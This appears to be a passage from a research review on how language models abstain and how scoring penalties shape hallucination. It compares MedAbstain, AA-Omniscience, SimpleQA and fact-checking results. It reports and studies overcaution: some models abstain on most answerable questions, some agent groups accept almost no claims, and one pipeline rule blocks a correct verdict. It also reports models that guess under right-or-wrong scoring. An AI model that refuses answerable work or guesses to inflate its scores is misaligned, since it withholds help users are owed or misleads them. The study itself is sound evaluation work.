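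In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) ran a related test, MedAbstain, on multiple-choice medical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete the most important fact from each question and added an option to abstain. Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38. The models in this check, all Qwen models, abstained on only 5 of those 38.

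The table gives results for five Qwen2.5 models on 700 clinical questions from AMBOSS, a private collection. The models reasoned step by step and saw no worked examples. Here d′ compares how often a model abstained with and without the important fact.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact removed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18.4% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0 |
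| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.4% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.7% | 23.1% | 27.9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9% | 56.4% | 65.9% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.7% | 14.9% | 21.4% | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises with size, but the abstention rate doesn't. The 7B model abstained on more than half of the complete questions, far more often than the 14B model. The two models have the same d′, so the 7B model had a lower threshold for abstaining but was no better at detecting a missing fact.

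Machcha and colleagues conclude that increasing size brings little improvement. The improvement is small, but d′ does rise with size in this family. Each value has a standard error of about 0.08, so the increase from 0 to 0.25 is probably real. Even so, the larger models hardly distinguished complete questions from incomplete ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it stated that only one option was correct and instructed the models to select it.

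GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model in this test, at 82%. Its reported abstention rate is zero in every condition, but this may be an error rather than a sign that a strong model never declines to answer. All four OpenAI models have rates of exactly zero, even in conditions that offered no option to abstain, where the other models have no entry. In one comparison, GPT-4o also has identical accuracy and uncertainty figures for the complete and altered questions.

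### The newest models

The models in AbstentionBench and MedAbstain date from 2025 or earlier. AA-Omniscience has results for much newer ones. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. They report accuracy separately from what they call the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

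This is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer. It differs from selective risk, which is the share of answers given that are wrong. If accuracy is *A* and the hallucination rate is *H*, the model answers a share *H*(1 − *A*) of all questions wrongly. Leaving aside partly right answers, the share of its answers that are right is

*A* / (*A* + *H*(1 − *A*)).

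The table applies these formulas to models from 2025 and 2026. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and the first row for Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. It also gives each model a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy likewise follows from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate.

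| Test | Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Original | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Original | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Original | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Original | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 75% |
| Original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 74% |
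| Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 76% |
| Version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 93% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 10% more of the questions. With 6,000 questions, chance can't explain a gap this large. So leading models can have the same accuracy but differ in reliability, at least when they answer from memory.

The newest models know much more than those of 2025 and are right more often when they answer, but their hallucination rates haven't always fallen. Artificial Analysis attributes Fable 5's high net score to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 got about 1.8% more of the questions right than Fable 5, and 1.8% more wrong. Similarly, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

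Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a leading model can be much better at judging when to answer. It got about 9% fewer of the questions right than Fable 5.1, but 17% fewer wrong. It can't have done this by declining at random, because it would then have to be able to answer about 93% of the questions correctly, and the most accurate model got only 68% right.

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate is not enough by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of the 2025 models in the table, but its answers were right slightly less often than GPT-5's.

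These results don't show how much size contributes, because developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, and newer models also differ from older ones in their training. Among the models with public sizes in 2025, the larger ones were usually more accurate but didn't always have a higher net score. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, mainly because its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lower ones.

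AA-Omniscience also tests whether a model recognises the limits of its memory. Recognising that an abstract doesn't settle a claim is a different ability, and there is much less evidence on how well leading models do it. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did well on their six cases of partial and conflicting evidence, but they didn't compare it with a smaller model from the same family.

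## Scores that count declining to answer

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model loses nothing by guessing. A test can remove this incentive by penalizing errors, but someone then has to decide how many points to subtract for each one.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best policy under right-or-wrong scoring. If one of a finite set of possible answers is right, at least one of them must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. On a verification test with three labels, the most likely label has a probability of at least one third. A model with accurate probabilities that abstained on 30 claims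 would therefore give up at least ten points on average.

The paper, published in *Nature*, connects this result to how developers build models. Models first learn to predict text, which leaves them unsure of facts that seldom appear in it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the theory predicts that a model at this stage will give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten such tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could score that reply below an answer containing factual errors.

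The scoring argument applies to verification. A correct NEI earns credit but abstaining earns none, so a model scores best by always giving the most likely of the three labels. The birthday argument is about facts recalled from memory, so it doesn't explain why a model misjudges an abstract it has just read.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

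*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). Calling this threshold *t* and solving for the penalty gives

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 version of the OpenAI paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) A test can create the same incentive by awarding *t* points for abstaining and nothing for an error. This is Chow's rule again, with the loss for abstaining, *d*, equal to 1 − *t*.

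The threshold changes if a correct NEI also earns a point and an incorrect one costs nothing. A model that considers NEI right with probability *p*_NEI should answer "supported" only if its probability of support is above

*t* + (1 − *t*) *p*_NEI.

With a penalty of 1 and a 40% chance that NEI is right, the model would need to assign support a probability of 70% rather than 50%.

Penalties for errors are much older than language models. Earlier versions of the American SAT subtracted marks for wrong answers, and India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, still does. The instructions told students about the deduction, so they could work out when to guess. Researchers who penalised language models usually applied the penalty when scoring the answers, without stating it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in each question,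 and want the best-known existing tests to do the same.

### What happened when the penalty was stated

Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with four models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table shows the effect of this check when the questions didn't mention scoring. The last column gives the penalty above which the check improves the model's score.

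| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, and it improves a score that deducts as little as half a point per error. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason.

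Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised all four models' penalised scores by between 0.03 and 0.20 points per question. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.05 to 0.18. The models therefore took some account of the stakes, but not enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had never answered.

Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, however, they replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The accuracy gain of one or two points there is evidence for choosing between two answers, not for abstaining.

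They also reran the earlier SimpleQA comparison of two small OpenAI models. Without instructions about scoring, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%, but when the question included an instruction to always guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate without instructions because it abstained more often. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

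### A penalty that reverses a ranking

The counts from Pavlíček and colleagues, who gave each model the same fixed evidence for 300 claims, show how the choice of penalty can decide which model is better. The 9B model gave 153 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones, and the 27B model gave 118 and 28. If NEI scores zero, their totals are 153 − 50*L* and 118 − 28*L*. These are equal when

*L* = (153 − 118) / (50 − 28) = 35 / 22 ≈ 1.6,

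which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.61. The larger model is better for anyone who thinks an error costs more than that.

If a correct NEI earns a point, the totals become 186 − 50*L* and 156 − 28*L*, and the break-even penalty falls to 30 / 22, or about 1.4. At that penalty, a false verdict scores 1 + *L*, or about 2.4, points less than a right answer. This nearly matches the earlier comparison of these models, in which a false verdict had to be more than twice as harmful as an unnecessary NEI.

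The next table scores NEI as zero and adds the other systems.

| System | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Score, penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 153 | 50 | 153 | 103 | 3 | −297 |
| Majority of five 9B runs | 163 | 49 | 163 | 114 | 16 | −278 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 118 | 28 | 118 | 90 | 34 | −134 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 121 | 38 | 121 | 83 | 7 | −221 |
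| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 57 | 22 | 57 | 35 | −9 | −141 |
| Always NEI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority verdict from five runs of the 9B model scores higher than a single run at every penalty, because it gives more right verdicts and fewer wrong ones. Whether the 9B or the 27B model is better depends on how heavily a user penalizes errors. At a penalty of 9, neither is worth using, because a program that always answers NEI scores higher than both.

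The break-even point is only a rough estimate. If the two models' errors were independent, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 12 points with no penalty, 31 at a penalty of 3 and 79 at a penalty of 9. The 27B model's lead of 31 points at a penalty of 3 could easily be due to chance, while its lead of 163 at a penalty of 9 is about twice the standard error. High penalties make scores noisier because a few wrong verdicts determine most of the total.

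Pavlíček and colleagues didn't tell either model about a penalty. If told that an error loses 3 points, the 9B model might withhold its weakest verdicts and overtake the 27B model. OpenAI argues for stating the threshold because one model could then be best at every threshold, whereas only a model that is always right is sure to be best for everyone when the threshold is unstated.

### Do models respond to the stakes?

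Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a stated threshold or merely react to the mention of abstaining. The main experiment used four small open models, each at three stages of training, and 500 factual questions. When the question included a 75% threshold, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

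A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. One version of OLMo 3 did this on 40% of the questions. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

These models have three to eight billion parameters. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, abstaining more at higher thresholds in all but one case. Large models can still be far from the stated rule. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they could lose as many as 100 points for an error, a penalty that makes answering worthwhile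 only above 99% confidence. In Moon's summary, stating such penalties and thresholds only partly changed the models' abstention.

The wording around a question can matter more than the stakes. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often if the user insisted on a claim. The user asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of these abstentions may just have been refusals to confirm it.

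Moon then trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the easier threshold of 30%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at a 75% threshold, up from 5% or less.

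Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The models that could reply "I abstain" answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. With a penalty of 1, the outside threshold gained about 18 points per 100 questions, and the models' own decisions gained 5.

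The advantage depended on suitable data. When Moon set up the conversion on general trivia and applied it to questions about mostly obscure subjects, the method did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%.

These results don't necessarily refute Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Developers have had little reason to train models to follow a stated penalty, and an open-rubric test would reveal when a model fails to do so. But for now, a model may ignore a penalty stated in the question.

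### The cost of abstaining too often

Subtracting points for errors can make a system look safe because it hardly ever decides anything. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 study, tested whether groups of AI agents that propose and criticise scientific claims make fewer false discoveries. It covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted claims that are actually invalid:

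false discovery rate = invalid claims accepted / all claims accepted.

In these groups, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became so cautious that they often answered "Uncertain". In many conditions the false discovery rate was undefined, because a system that accepts no claims has a rate of 0/0. A rate of zero is also almost meaningless when a system accepts only one or two claims.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake: it accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A program that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of invalid claims in the test, so the 0.75 may reflect the mix of claims as much as GPT-5.4's judgement. Since the same procedure pushed models in opposite directions, a developer can't assume that adding a critic will make a system more careful.

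A system can also abstain needlessly because of the rules around its model. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. Three of the passages gave much lower figures, between 8.2% and 10.9%. Working alone, both Qwen models and Gemma correctly answered "refuted", but none of the six versions of the Tribunal reached a verdict. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe, the auditor found that the passages contradicted the claim, but the program rejected the finding because the claim didn't specify a time period.

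To measure how much is lost, a researcher has to know what the model would have answered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) let models decline a question and then made them give their best guess anyway. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results, as shares of all questions, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined, but best guess right |
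|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45% | 52% | 3% | under 1% |
| Told to reply "I don't know" if unsure | 23% | 6% | 71% | 26% |
| Least confident answers withheld | 38% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 9% |

I-CALM is a prompt that includes a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 70% confident.

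The plain instruction to say "I don't know" made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it could have got right. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. For GPT-5 mini, the instruction prevented 45 errors for every 23 right answers it lost, so it was still better than no instruction if the penalty for an error was more than about half a point. I-CALM lost far fewer right answers, but ranking answers by confidence worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini.

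Zong and colleagues found that, of the prompt's three parts, the announced reward for declining had the strongest effect. This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that models ignored the threshold, which was also the reward for declining. Moon suggests that models may react to whether declining is rewarded but hardly to how large the reward is.

### Who sets the penalty

Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it causes. OpenAI considers this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with misstating how many people a lift can carry. They propose stating the threshold explicitly, so that every model is scored under the same known rule even if the threshold is arbitrary.

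Even when the scoring rule is known, the choice of penalty can favour one model. The developer of the 9B model could publish results at a penalty of 1 and the developer of the 27B model at a penalty of 3, and each model would appear better. Publishing scores at several penalties avoids this. A single penalty also penalises all false verdicts equally, whereas Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that affirming an unsupported claim is worse than rejecting a supported one. A test for medical claims could set a separate penalty for each type of error.

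Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on open-rubric tests and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. A test with a hidden penalty suited to each question would better measure how well a model judges the stakes, but its makers would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports changing the well-known tests but doubts that this is enough to make models reliable. Ravikumar wants the tests to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to report each model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues object to treating calibration as a measure of false answers, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

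### What to report

The table compares five ways to report results, using the 9B and 27B models as the example.

| Result | 9B | 27B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on supported, refuted and NEI claims | 69%, 70%, 73% | 42%, 70%, 84% | how far to trust a particular verdict |
| Errors among decided verdicts | 25% | 19% | how many claims the model leaves undecided |
| Risk at fixed coverage | not reported | not reported | how often the model would choose to answer |
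| Score at penalties of 1 and 3 | 103 and 3 | 90 and 34 | whether a model is more skilled or just more cautious |
| Verdicts with the evidence withheld, of 300 | 43 | 21 | whether the model decides when it should |

Recall for each label shows most directly where models differ, but it can be imprecise for rare labels. The development set of AVeriTeC has only 35 NEI claims, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used all of them. If a model gets 80% of those right, the standard error of its recall is nearly 7 percentage points.

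*Propose, Critique, Falsify* found that a system can lower its error rate on the claims it decides by deciding very few. Comparing systems by risk at a fixed coverage, which is the error rate when each decides the same share of claims, prevents this. But it doesn't show whether a model would choose a sensible share by itself.

Penalised scores combine right answers, errors and abstentions, and users can weight these by how much each matters to them. The scores depend on how the test scores NEI, so a published score should state this. It should also include the abstention rate at each penalty, since Moon's results show that frequent abstention does not prove that a model is following the rule.

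Withholding the evidence can reveal a weakness that the other results don't show. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the 9B model's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one. With the evidence present, this raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 195. With the evidence withheld, when every decided verdict counts as an error, it made the result 5 percentage points worse. A program that always answers NEI would get a perfect score on the second test, so that test is useful only alongside the first.

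Researchers should also count technical failures separately. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) does this for a system designed to change a verdict to NEI when no passage clearly supports it. If crashes also counted as NEI, a system that crashed often would appear cautious.

Readers can calculate the score at any penalty, including different penalties for different errors, from the same table of answers by gold label that gives recall and precision. Releasing each answer with its confidence score would also let them calculate risk at any coverage. Only the test with the evidence withheld requires running the models again.

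All five results are still based on a system's labels, and a system can reach the right label through a bad argument. In an earlier experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues read the three cases in which the Tribunal had corrected the single model's verdict. The reasoning was faulty in two of them.
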